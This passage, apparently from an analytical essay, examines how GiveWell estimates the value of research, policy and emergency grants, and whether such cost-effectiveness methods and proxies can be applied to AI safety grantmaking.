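| Money at stake each year | $34.4 million | Guessed |
| Years of funding affected | 10 | Borrowed, but also an assumption there |
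| Gain per dollar redirected | 1x cash | Guessed |
| Discount rate | 4% | Borrowed |

The trial has about a 20% chance of leading GiveWell to fund glasses when it otherwise would not have (95% × 70% × 30%), and about a 20% chance of leading it to drop them when it otherwise would have funded them (95% × 30% × 70%). In the spreadsheet, $10.3 million a year moves towards glasses in the first case and $24.1 million a year moves away from them in the second. The expected gain is therefore 20% × $34.4 million × 1x, equal to about $6.9 million given as cash each year. Over ten years, after discounting, that comes to about $56 million, or 15x the cost of the grant.

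GiveWell averaged this with results for thresholds of 8x and 12x to get 14x. It then subtracted 20% in case the trial's results were misleading and 10% in case someone else would have paid for the trial, and added 20% for the trial's influence on other funders, for a final score of 13x. About 70% of the value came from the chance to stop funding glasses if they turned out worse than hoped.

GiveWell seems to have applied one probability twice. The 30% chance that it would not have funded glasses anyway is already part of the first 20%, but GiveWell also multiplies $34.4 million by it to get $10.3 million. It treats the 70% the same way in the second case. If GiveWell would fund glasses either fully or not at all, the whole $34.4 million would move in both cases, and the final score would be about 25x. This error would make the score too low, but other guesses could easily offset it, since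 halving the gain per dollar would halve the score.

GiveWell (2018) estimated that testing two young charities, New Incentives and Charity Science Health, would be worth about 7x to 11x. Brown recounts that a $4 million grant paid for a trial of New Incentives at 167 vaccination clinics. New Incentives' payments raised the share of fully vaccinated infants 1.7 times as much as GiveWell had expected, and GiveWell later granted the programme more than $100 million. If each of those dollars did just 1x more good than it would have done elsewhere, the trial was worth about 25x its cost before discounting.

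The other trial tested No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor rural families send someone away to find work between harvests. GiveWell contributed $250,000. The programme had no effect on migration in 2017 and raised it by 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year.

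Brown chose these cases to illustrate the value of research, so they can't be used to estimate how often such grants succeed. GiveWell made 18 grants of this kind in 2025, worth about $39 million, including one for GiveDirectly to test variations on its cash programme. Research is more valuable when the budget is larger, because the same result can be used to redirect more money.

### Bringing a law forward

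A campaign for a new law rarely causes something that would otherwise never have happened, so GiveWell counts only the years gained:

value of a policy grant = chance that the grant makes the difference × years brought forward × harm avoided per year

Lead paint is a simple example. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that helps governments regulate it, roughly estimates that without its help, they would do so at least five years later. LEEP compares children's health and future income with and without its work, and estimates that it spends $4.49 for each year of healthy life gained, or the equivalent in income.

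An analyst has to guess whether manufacturers will obey the law, but surveyors can check this later by testing paint in shops. In Malawi, the market share of paint containing lead fell from 67% to 24% between 2021 and 2023, after LEEP worked with the national standards bureau. LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports significant falls in Ghana and Pakistan too. These results don't show when the governments would have acted without LEEP.

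GiveWell's own best-documented policy grants went to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention (CPSP), which helps governments identify and ban the pesticides responsible for most suicide deaths. GiveWell's *Considering policy advocacy organizations* (2018) describes the first grant, $1.3 million in August 2017, as a new type of work for GiveWell. In January 2021 it recommended about $7 million more over three years. Just over half of the expected benefit came from China:

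| Input for China | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from pesticide suicide each year | 45,000 | Borrowed (older studies, adjusted down) |
| Chance that CPSP affects policy | 30% | Guessed |
| Average share of deaths covered by any bans | 18.7% | Guessed |
| Share of those deaths that effective bans prevent | 79% | Borrowed (hospital records elsewhere) |
| Allowance for weak enforcement | 85% | Guessed |
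| Years brought forward | 9 | Guessed |
| Allowance for deaths falling anyway | 89% | Guessed |
| **Expected deaths averted** | **about 13,500** | |

Across all countries, GiveWell expected the grant to avert about 26,000 deaths, at roughly $280 each. It valued averting each death at 80% of the value of averting an adult death from malaria, and deducted 30% for possible harm to farming. After these and smaller adjustments, the grant scored about 50x.

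The grant would still score well if some of the assumptions were badly wrong. The score would be about 25x if CPSP achieved nothing in China, and about 12x if its work brought bans forward by two years instead of nine. Possible harm to farming is more worrying. GiveWell calculates in *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* that a 1% fall in farm revenue in India would cancel out the benefit of cutting pesticide suicides there by 60%. Studies in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no visible effect of bans on farm output, but GiveWell concedes that a 1% loss would be very hard to detect.

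The evidence that pesticide bans reduce deaths comes from observational studies, not randomized trials. A review found 12 studies in six countries, and suicide rates fell after bans in five of those countries. In Sri Lanka, the rate halved between 1995 and 2005, but the studies there had no comparison group, and some bans had no visible effect. GiveWell also found a large RCT of an alternative policy, giving households lockable boxes for their pesticides, but it showed no clear benefit.

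In 2017, two GiveWell staff members estimated the chance of a relevant ban in Nepal at 33% and 55%. In 2019, Nepal banned two pesticides that together accounted for about 55% of its pesticide suicides. The staff members had given lower odds for India, 5% to 10% for a national ban and 15% to 35% for a ban in at least one state, and neither happened. GiveWell was 95% confident that Nepal would not have banned the two pesticides without the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention (CPSP), partly because a Nepalese official said that pesticide suicide had not been a major focus before.

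GiveWell (2017) estimated that the first grant would be worth about 9x, and GiveWell later raised this to 44x. Nepal's decision is a success, but the 44x still depends on the guess of nine years and on about 380 averted deaths a year that nobody has counted. CPSP reports in GiveWell's *A conversation with Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, May 19, 2021* (2021) that an earlier Nepalese ban took about ten years to detectably affect suicide rates. If the 2019 bans take as long, the data may not show their effect until about 2029. Coefficient Giving has now given CPSP more than $20 million.

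### Three quick models for Cameroon

In 2025 GiveWell made 25 grants in direct response to the US aid cuts. GiveWell's *ALIMA* (2026) explains one of them, $1.9 million for the Alliance for International Medical Action (ALIMA). The US had cancelled ALIMA's funding. ALIMA supports about 16 health facilities in the far north of Cameroon, a conflict area with a camp of 80,000 displaced people, and treats malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and other illnesses. GiveWell investigated the grant in about six weeks instead of its usual two to three months.

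Instead of one full model, GiveWell built three simple ones:

| Model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Estimate deaths averted from the types of treatment given | 8x |
| Population | Compare with community health programmes GiveWell had already assessed | about 9x |
| Patients | Adapt GiveWell's malnutrition model to sicker patients | 7x to 8x |

In the consultation model, ALIMA treats about 33,000 children under five. About 3% would die without treatment, and treatment prevents 46% of those deaths, which gives 433 deaths averted. GiveWell adds 104 deaths averted among older people and then applies six adjustments. It seems to have added their percentages, for a net cut of 30%. Multiplying the adjustments would give a cost-effectiveness estimate of about 7x instead of 8x.

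The treatments have well-established benefits. GiveWell was much less sure how many patients would die without them. A death rate from 1% to 7% would put the score between 4x and 22x. GiveWell also guessed that 30% of patients would find care without ALIMA, partly because ALIMA provides about two thirds of the medical staff.

The three models gave similar results, which somewhat reassured GiveWell. But GiveWell had relied heavily on ALIMA's own data, so the models could share the same errors. All three scores were below the 10x threshold that GiveWell applied to this grant. It approved the grant because it thought benefits outside the models, such as help with vaccine delivery and disease outbreaks, would bring the programme above the threshold.

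According to Arizona Public Radio (2026), the estimated number of lives saved at first seemed implausibly high to GiveWell. On 30 May 2025, the director of a local hospital told GiveWell that losing ALIMA would be a catastrophe. This persuaded GiveWell that the estimate was probably about right, and it approved the grant on 3 June. The director knew far more about the hospital than GiveWell could learn in six weeks, but he also had strong reasons to want ALIMA to stay.

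GiveWell reported that by December 2025 the programme was running again and on track to treat the expected number of children. This confirms the delivery forecast but not the estimated death rate or the guess about who would have found care elsewhere.

A quick decision made sense because ALIMA had already withdrawn some staff, and GiveWell expected it to withdraw the rest by December without new money. A few more months of research could have improved the estimate but would have meant more layoffs and possibly permanent closures. The grant also lasted only a year, which limited the loss if the decision proved wrong.

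### Whether the expansion is justified

If GiveWell funded only programmes with direct trials, it could not have helped Nepal ban the two pesticides or funded the trial that led it to name New Incentives a Top Charity. GiveWell says it is often less certain about individual grants from the All Grants Fund, but it believes that together they do the most good per dollar.

If GiveWell always overestimates how much sooner a campaign gets a policy passed, twenty policy grants will all look too good, and spreading money across them won't correct the error. The optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest-scoring options to be overestimated, is also a bigger risk when scores are based on guesses. GiveWell says its estimates tend to fall as it learns more, and that CPSP's 50x is less informative than a Top Charity's score.

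GiveWell sometimes gives such estimates a smaller role. In 2021 it funded Pure Earth, a charity that works to reduce lead exposure. GiveWell's *Pure Earth* describes the cost-effectiveness analysis as a way to organise the case for the grant, not as the main argument for it. GiveWell would not have been surprised if the grant proved much better or much worse than additional funding for its Top Charities. Coefficient Giving also has to judge how often policy grants succeed and how long their effects last, and it thinks GiveWell might be the more sceptical of the two on these points.

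Many of the guesses in these grants are easier to check than the effect of deworming on adult income. Within a few years, GiveWell can see whether a charity has grown, a government has passed a law or a trial has changed GiveWell's grants. It can then compare the results with its forecasts, as it did for Nepal and India. To learn whether it is too optimistic, it would need to do this for all its early grants, not only the memorable ones. This comparison can't check guesses about how many years sooner a law passed because of a grant, since even a perfect record of which laws passed would not show when they would have passed without the grant.

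## Which steps need a track record, tested on an AI safety grant

A grant's "track record" can refer to the intervention, the organisation or the evaluator. An intervention has a record if researchers have observed its effects before, as they have for mosquito nets. An organisation has one if it has delivered a programme before, at a known cost and to a known number of people. An evaluator has one if it has made predictions and later checked them. A grant can have one of these without the others. For example, a new charity that hands out nets uses a proven intervention but has no history of delivery.

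AI safety grants are a hard case for GiveWell's method. They pay for research, training or policy work meant to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. The organisations that do this work can build a record of delivering it. But no such catastrophe has happened, so nobody has measured how much a programme reduces the chance of one.

### What each step has to observe

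The table below shows the record each step of the method needs. The last column uses a programme that trains AI safety researchers as an example.

| Step | What the evaluator must observe | Record needed | What the training grant can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | How often the harm happens | Past cases of the harm | Forecasts only |
| Effect size | Outcomes with and without the programme, many times | Intervention | Jobs and papers, not catastrophes |
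| Discount for doubt | How similar findings fared when others repeated them | Similar interventions | Very little |
| Plausibility cap | Indirect evidence of the largest possible effect | Related interventions | A weak limit: no grant can remove more risk than exists |
| Adjustment for place | How conditions differ from those in the trial | Intervention, in several settings | Little, since future AI may differ from today's |
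| Delivery | Costs, people reached, use | Organisation | Costs, fellows, later jobs |
| Moral weights | What people value | None | The usual weights, plus a choice about future generations |
| Leverage, funging, room for more funding | Other funders' budgets and plans | None of the three | Good information, if funders will talk |
| Ranges of uncertainty | How often past ranges contained the true value | Evaluator | Near-term forecasts only |
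| Red teaming | The calculation and its sources | None for the arithmetic | Whatever the evaluator publishes |
| Lookback | Results to compare with the prediction | Evaluator | Jobs and papers, not catastrophes |

Moral weights don't need a track record, because an evaluator can decide how bad a catastrophe would be before one happens. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), an estimate by a first-year university student, includes future generations and puts the number of people at stake at about 90 billion, 11 times the number alive today. People may disagree about whether to count the 82 billion who are not yet born, but evidence about past grants would not settle that.

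For funging, an evaluator can study other funders' budgets and plans, as GiveWell does for malaria, without knowing whether the programme works.

The burden, the effect size, the discount and the lookback all need outcomes that recur and can be counted. GiveWell can take 5% off the trial results for nets because researchers have seen how often published medical findings turn out to be too high. There is no comparable record of past attempts to prevent AI catastrophes.

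Without past cases, estimates of the burden vary widely. The student's article cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. That same year, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. The definitions differ, but the highest figure is about 66 times the lowest. By comparison, the widest gap GiveWell found in its burden data was a factor of 3.5, between the two main estimates of maternal deaths in Nigeria.

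An evaluator of AI safety grants can build its own forecasting track record, but only on events that can be checked soon enough. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) have both tried to build one. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that GiveWell had rated 17% likely on average happened 25% of the time, while events it thought probable happened slightly less often than it predicted.

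Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants in all areas and scored 743 of them as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff did only a little better than always saying 50%, although they usually spent seconds or minutes on each forecast. They also mostly scored their own predictions.

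Typical predictions were that a grantee would hire certain staff or that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Only 13% were about outcomes four or more years away. There is little evidence on how well people forecast over longer periods. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts that covered ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. A funder can therefore show that it predicts well whether a training programme will fill its places, but that is little evidence that it can predict the programme's effect on a catastrophe decades away.

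### A $1 million grant to train researchers

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The grant and its numbers are invented, except for the cost of a place. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* includes a reader's estimate that one more place at MATS, a major programme of this kind, costs $20,000 to $25,000. The example uses $25,000.

| Step | Assumption | Result so far |
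|---|---|---|
| Places the grant pays for | $25,000 each | 40 fellows |
| Fellows who then take a safety research job | 50% | 20 researchers |
| Researchers the field would not otherwise have had | 50% | 10 researchers |
| Time each spends in the field | 5 years | 50 researcher-years |
| Deduction for displaced funding | −20% | 40 researcher-years |

The grant buys 40 additional years of research at $25,000 each. The programme can count its fellows and ask them later where they work. It could also run an RCT by choosing at random among applicants close to the admission threshold, then comparing how many of the admitted and rejected applicants find jobs. The trial still wouldn't show whether an employer that hired a fellow would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

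To estimate lives saved, the evaluator needs one more step:

expected deaths averted = added researcher-years × cut in the chance of catastrophe per researcher-year × people who would die

For simplicity, the calculation leaves out future generations and assumes the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. The table varies only the middle term.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe per researcher-year | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
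|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 32 | $31,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 320 | $3,100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3,200 | $310 |
| 1 in 10 million | 32,000 | $31 |
| 1 in 1 million | 320,000 | $3 |

The input and the resulting cost per death averted both vary by a factor of 10,000. In the top row of the table, the grant costs almost six times as much per death averted as nets, which avert a death for $5,500. In the bottom row, it looks more than 1,700 times as cost-effective as nets.

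The other inputs matter much less. Suppose the share of fellows who find jobs is anywhere from 30% to 70%, the share who would not otherwise have joined the field is from 25% to 75%, and their time in it is from three to eight years. Moving all three from their lowest values to their highest changes the answer by a factor of only about 19. Better monitoring would narrow those ranges but would not change the factor of 10,000.

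A range this wide is plausible. One reader of the survey thought the impact of even very able technical researchers might vary by a factor of more than 10,000. Survey respondents with experience in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, compared different uses of money. In the 50 usable answers, the median value of one more researcher was $125,000, about five times the cost of a place in the example. But this value was measured in money given to a good grantmaker, so it doesn't show how many lives a researcher or a grantmaker saves.

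The student's article needed the same missing number. Nobody had measured the effect, so the author wrote, "I'll have to make it up," and assumed that each doubling of all safety research ever done cuts the risk by 5%, based on a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%. The author also assumed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and about 15,000 researcher-years of total effort. If the benefit of a doubling is spread evenly over another 15,000 researcher-years, each one cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 40 million (5% × 0.75% ÷ 15,000). The invented grant would then avert a death for $125.

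The article credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that it had forecast 25%. The author had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. With 25%, the same calculation gives a cost of less than $4. The author now endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The table also assumes that safety research does no harm. One commenter on the student's article argued that much past research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If half of all research-years cut the risk and the other half raised it by the same amount, the expected benefit would be zero, however many fellows found jobs. Trials have tested the same assumption for nets by comparing deaths with and without them, and found fewer deaths with nets.

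### The debate over an "AI safety GiveWell"

In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Even a rough figure would help, such as how much a $10 million donation to one organisation would reduce the risk of extinction by 2035.

Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models, answered that there was no such evaluator. He thought nobody could produce that figure with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Someone could make a very rough estimate, but would have to make up some of the inputs. Readers would disagree about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated and offered to produce them for a fee.

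Dickens at first said nobody had tried, then corrected himself when another reader mentioned work by Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher. But Sempere says in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) that he did not arrive at GiveWell-style estimates. To do so, he would have had to put numbers on the remaining uncertainties for each organisation and convert its results to a common unit. One organisation he reviewed studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Its model gave a 95% chance that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. When Sempere entered his own inputs, the chance fell to about 50%.

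Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before working on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on trials that took years, including one she mentioned that took eight years from start to publication.

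Some obstacles are social. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, said that people in AI safety know one another well and share their opinions privately, so publishing criticism takes a thick skin. He also thought the large funders had little to gain from publishing their analyses. A commenter in an earlier discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, thought there was too little candid evaluation and that many views about AI projects were based on intuition. These obstacles would remain even if someone could measure the effect of research on the risk.

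A staff member of Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, agreed that the field has no equivalent of GiveWell but said that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates. The staff member did not say what outcome the estimates measure. This matters because a cost per trained researcher is far easier to defend than a cost per life saved.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a single ranking was doomed because people disagree about fundamental questions. He suggested making estimates conditional on stated assumptions. In the training example, an evaluator could publish one result for readers who think a year of research cuts the risk by 1 in 1 billion and another for those who think it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million.

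### Nottingham's attempt

A few months before that discussion, Nottingham (2025) described in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* how she had spent about 20 hours trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of extra donations to AI safety non-profits. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to assess one by one, so she began by sorting them.

She distinguished "guarding" (checks that stop companies from building or releasing unsafe AI) from "robustness" (techniques that make the AI systems themselves safer). She put organisations that support either kind of work in a separate group. She then focused on robustness work relevant to AI far more capable than people, partly because she thought it was the hardest for outsiders to judge and other funders were neglecting its evaluation. That left 13 organisations, six of which were publicly asking for donations. She was "pretty unsure" how to rank those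 six.

Nottingham therefore ended with a classification and a shortlist instead of cost-effectiveness estimates. This is only weak evidence that such estimates are impossible, because 20 hours is very little time. GiveWell's investigation of a single grant, to ALIMA in Cameroon, took about six weeks, which was unusually quick.

Her main lesson was about other funders. Donors worry that large funders have already examined and rejected a project that asks the public for money, a problem economists call adverse selection. But the project may never have applied, or the funder may have had reasons that don't apply to other donors. Outsiders can't tell, because the large funders publish little of their reasoning. Timaeus, a research organisation, received a start-up grant through Manifund several months before Open Philanthropy funded it, so its early lack of support from a large funder did not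 mean it was a poor project.

Nottingham suggested that Manifund let experts comment anonymously and ask projects why they had not found money elsewhere. Both ideas would improve the assessment of the organisation and the estimate of funging, and neither requires a record of averted catastrophes. They would not help with the last step of the calculation, which she did not reach.

### Why GiveWell's guesses are different

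Defenders of AI safety estimates can reply that GiveWell guesses too. It adds 0.75 indirect deaths for each death from malaria and counts 13% of the deworming result, and it assumed a charity would bring pesticide bans in China forward by nine years. If these guesses are acceptable, rejecting a guess about AI research seems unfair.

GiveWell's lookbacks give the reply some support. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a vitamin A grant in Nigeria would avert about 450 deaths instead of the predicted 2,200. Both numbers come from models. Twelve days after publishing the page, GiveWell found an error in its other lookback. It corrected its estimate of the deaths that all its funding for New Incentives would avert from about 27,000 to about 45,000. It could not have found the error by checking the first estimate against a count of lives saved, because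 no such count exists.

The difference is in the last step, from the programme's immediate result to the outcome that matters. Researchers have counted deaths among children with and without nets, and GiveWell uses guesses to adjust the measured effect. For ALIMA, GiveWell could estimate that its least certain input, the share of patients who would die without treatment, was between 1% and 7%. Doctors have seen enough untreated illness to know that the share isn't one in a million, but nobody has comparable experience with which to rule out most of the rows in the training table.

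New measurements can also change GiveWell's answer, as data from Nigeria did for vitamin A. GiveWell increasingly pays for such evidence itself, as its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) explains. But no matter how many surveys of AI safety fellows a donor paid for, they would still have to rely on argument to estimate how much the fellows' work reduces the risk.

Some global health grants have only weak evidence for their last link, but the training grant has none. Nobody can observe the nine years in the pesticide model, also, and GiveWell has only one main trial for deworming's effect on income. But researchers have seen suicides fall after pesticide bans in several countries, and they can measure the incomes of dewormed children once they grow up.

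Two evaluators also agree less when the evidence is thinner. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which included many for policy and for research and development, the difference was roughly threefold. GiveWell warned that estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". The exercise did not cover AI safety, where even the outcome has no precedent.

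### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

This doesn't mean donors should refuse to estimate. The best argument for refusing is that a number made from guesses can look like a measurement. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a 2011 GiveWell post in which co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones.

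In the Bayesian formula that GiveWell tried for deworming, a model's estimate gets less weight when its typical error is larger. Suppose a donor starts out believing that good grants are typically within a factor of about 3 of 10x cash, and a rough model gives 10,000x with a typical error of a factor of about 30. If the donor treats both as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the model gets a tenth of the weight, and the middle of the updated range is 20x. If the model's typical error were a factor of 3, the middle would be about 320x.

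But a donor who already thought grants varied by a factor of 30 would also end up at about 320x using the rough model. So people who disagree about how much grants vary can respond very differently to the same estimate. The formula gives donors a reason to put little weight on a rough estimate, but they have to make the estimate before they can discount it.

A donor who refuses to estimate the effect of research still makes a judgement about it. One who funds the training programme instead of nets to save lives now at risk is acting as though a year of research cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1.8 billion, the reduction at which both cost $5,500 per death averted. A donor may find it easier to say whether the true reduction is above that threshold than to put a number on it.

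An explicit estimate also lets other people find mistakes. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, includes a quick calculation for GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI. He assumed a 12% chance that AI as capable as people arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind builds it in that case. GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%:

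12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points ≈ 0.16 percentage points

Sempere's answer was half of this, 0.081 points. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the five-point improvement already accounts for. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52 points. Multiplying the averages of his ranges gives about 0.052, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. He thought the estimate had risen about sixfold, but with both errors corrected it falls by about two thirds. GovAI might still be an excellent grant on either figure. Readers can find these errors only because Sempere published every input, and they couldn't check an unexplained opinion that GovAI was promising in the same way.

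Publishing the inputs doesn't make the estimate accurate, and a published number can mislead people before anyone corrects it. The student's 0.75% looked well sourced until a member of the forecasting group happened to read the article. Rough estimates can be worse than none if donors use them to rank charities without looking at the inputs, because the charity with the most generous guess about the last link will usually rank first.

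Comparing similar grants avoids part of this problem. If another programme adds a researcher-year for $50,000 instead of $25,000, and its graduates do equally valuable work, the cheaper programme is twice as cost-effective because the unknown effect of that work on the risk cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel out when a donor compares training with a campaign for new laws, or when one programme's graduates are much better than the other's.

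Sempere tested how well people make such comparisons. Six researchers who knew the field estimated the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants. At least five used two methods, one comparing pairs of grants and the other comparing each grant with a reference. In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for a grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the participants mostly agreed. Sempere treated this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have brought their answers together.

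For the invented grant, an evaluator could publish $25,000 per researcher-year as its finding and 1 in 1.8 billion as the break-even point. It could publish any estimate of lives saved as a separate calculation, with the last input left open. Two donors could then accept the same facts about the programme and still choose differently, because one thinks a year of research achieves ten times the break-even figure and the other thinks it achieves a tenth of it.

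## Substitutes for trial evidence in judging AI safety grants

When evaluators can't observe the outcome they care about, they can measure a proxy instead. Examples include the cost of adding a year of safety research and, in a water trial too small to show an effect on deaths, diarrhoea.

A useful proxy must be measurable, the grant must be able to change it, and it must keep moving with the outcome that matters even when people deliberately try to improve the proxy. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the two may have moved together for years only because something else caused both.

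Heart medicine provides a well-known example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took about 1,500 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on one of two drugs or switch to a placebo. Over about ten months, 8% of those on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo. The extra beats were largely a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs themselves did harm.

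Proxies for AI safety can fail in the same way. Good research tends to attract citations, but researchers who are paid to attract citations may choose fashionable topics. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

### Past work

*Our grantmaking process* lists an applicant's track record among the criteria used by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports projects meant to make advanced AI safer. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average score is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The managers also consider how the work is supposed to reduce AI risk, what extra money would add, and whether the project could do harm, such as by speeding up AI development.

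Past work is easy to check and hard to fake. A researcher's record of finishing papers, or an organisation's record of running courses on time, is a reasonable guide to whether they will deliver again, but it can't show that the earlier papers or courses made a catastrophe less likely.

The fund also backs people without a record in AI safety. Its managers count an early grant to Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, among their best, although other funders doubted that such videos were worthwhile. As evidence, the managers say his work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people. An applicant's record of success is therefore often another proxy, in this case audience size.

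### Jobs after training

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) argues that grantmakers have a strong record, with the training programme MATS as his main example. Coefficient Giving, where he used to work, first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

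But MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that good might have found jobs in the field anyway. If 60% of equally strong applicants do so without the programme, 100 fellows add 20 people to the field instead of 80, and each added person costs four times as much.

AI safety talent programmes rarely measure what would have happened without them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. Those that considered the counterfactual asked their participants about it. Donors have given such programmes at least $70 million. According to the audit, one organisation, Kairos, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.

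The random admission trial described earlier would be feasible. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, which has around 120 places. Over several cohorts, MATS could select 200 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. If 50% of the rejected group and 70% of the admitted group later found safety jobs, the trial would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the admitted group's rate were 60%, the trial would need almost 400 people in each group to have a similar chance.

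So far, MATS has studied its own selection process using mentors' evaluations, former fellows' publications and a survey. One part of this work, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, examines whether applicants' previous courses, time in the field and views about AI risks predict which of them the research teams want. The results can help MATS select the applicants its mentors would choose, but the mentors' choices are only guesses about who will do useful work.

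Job counts are also easy to inflate. A programme that donors reward for placements could admit people who already have job offers, or count any job with "safety" in the title.

### Minutes of attention

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund published the most detailed attempt to calculate a proxy per dollar, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). They compared people who make online videos about AI safety, using this formula:

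adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three terms are quality weights. An audience drawn at random from the whole world scores 1, and one with more influence or talent scores higher. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the person using the formula wants viewers to hear.

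Abramovitch estimated costs from grants and from what the creators told him, including the value of unpaid time. He found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, and he compared this with other ways to buy attention:

| Way to buy attention | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300, after quality weights |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 |
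| Paying YouTube to promote existing videos | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8, or 24 after weighting the audience |

The last three rows leave out the cost of making the video.

Subtracting advertising and sponsorship income from costs produces odd results. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so the formula divides its minutes by $250,000. With the same audience, its score would have been five times as high if it had earned another $200,000, and infinite if it had broken even.

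The estimates also contained a large error. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, pointed out that Abramovitch had underestimated how long people watched them by roughly a factor of ten. With the corrected time and Abramovitch's estimate of the cost, the clips produced 160 minutes of viewing per dollar instead of 18, before weighting for quality.

A correction like that is easy once someone supplies the data, but the quality weights are harder to settle. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1, and Trazzi thought it should be about 1. The clips therefore produce either 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, which is far worse than a good channel, or 160, which is as good as one. For Trazzi's longer YouTube videos, Abramovitch's weight was 0.2 and Trazzi's was 2.7.

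Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly because all of the about 50 people he asked to name AI safety video makers mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. But Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local gathering, and he conceded that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety. The answers suggest that the videos influenced some careers, but they don't show how many viewers were influenced.

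Viewing time is also a weak guide to what people do afterwards. One YouTube video with about 80,000 views, devoted almost entirely to asking viewers to email their representatives, led to more than 2,000 emails. Another video that promoted the same emailing tool had 1.4 million views but seems to have produced far fewer. A funder who paid per minute watched would have preferred the second video. Emails aren't the only goal, though, since a video may also start a career change that takes years.

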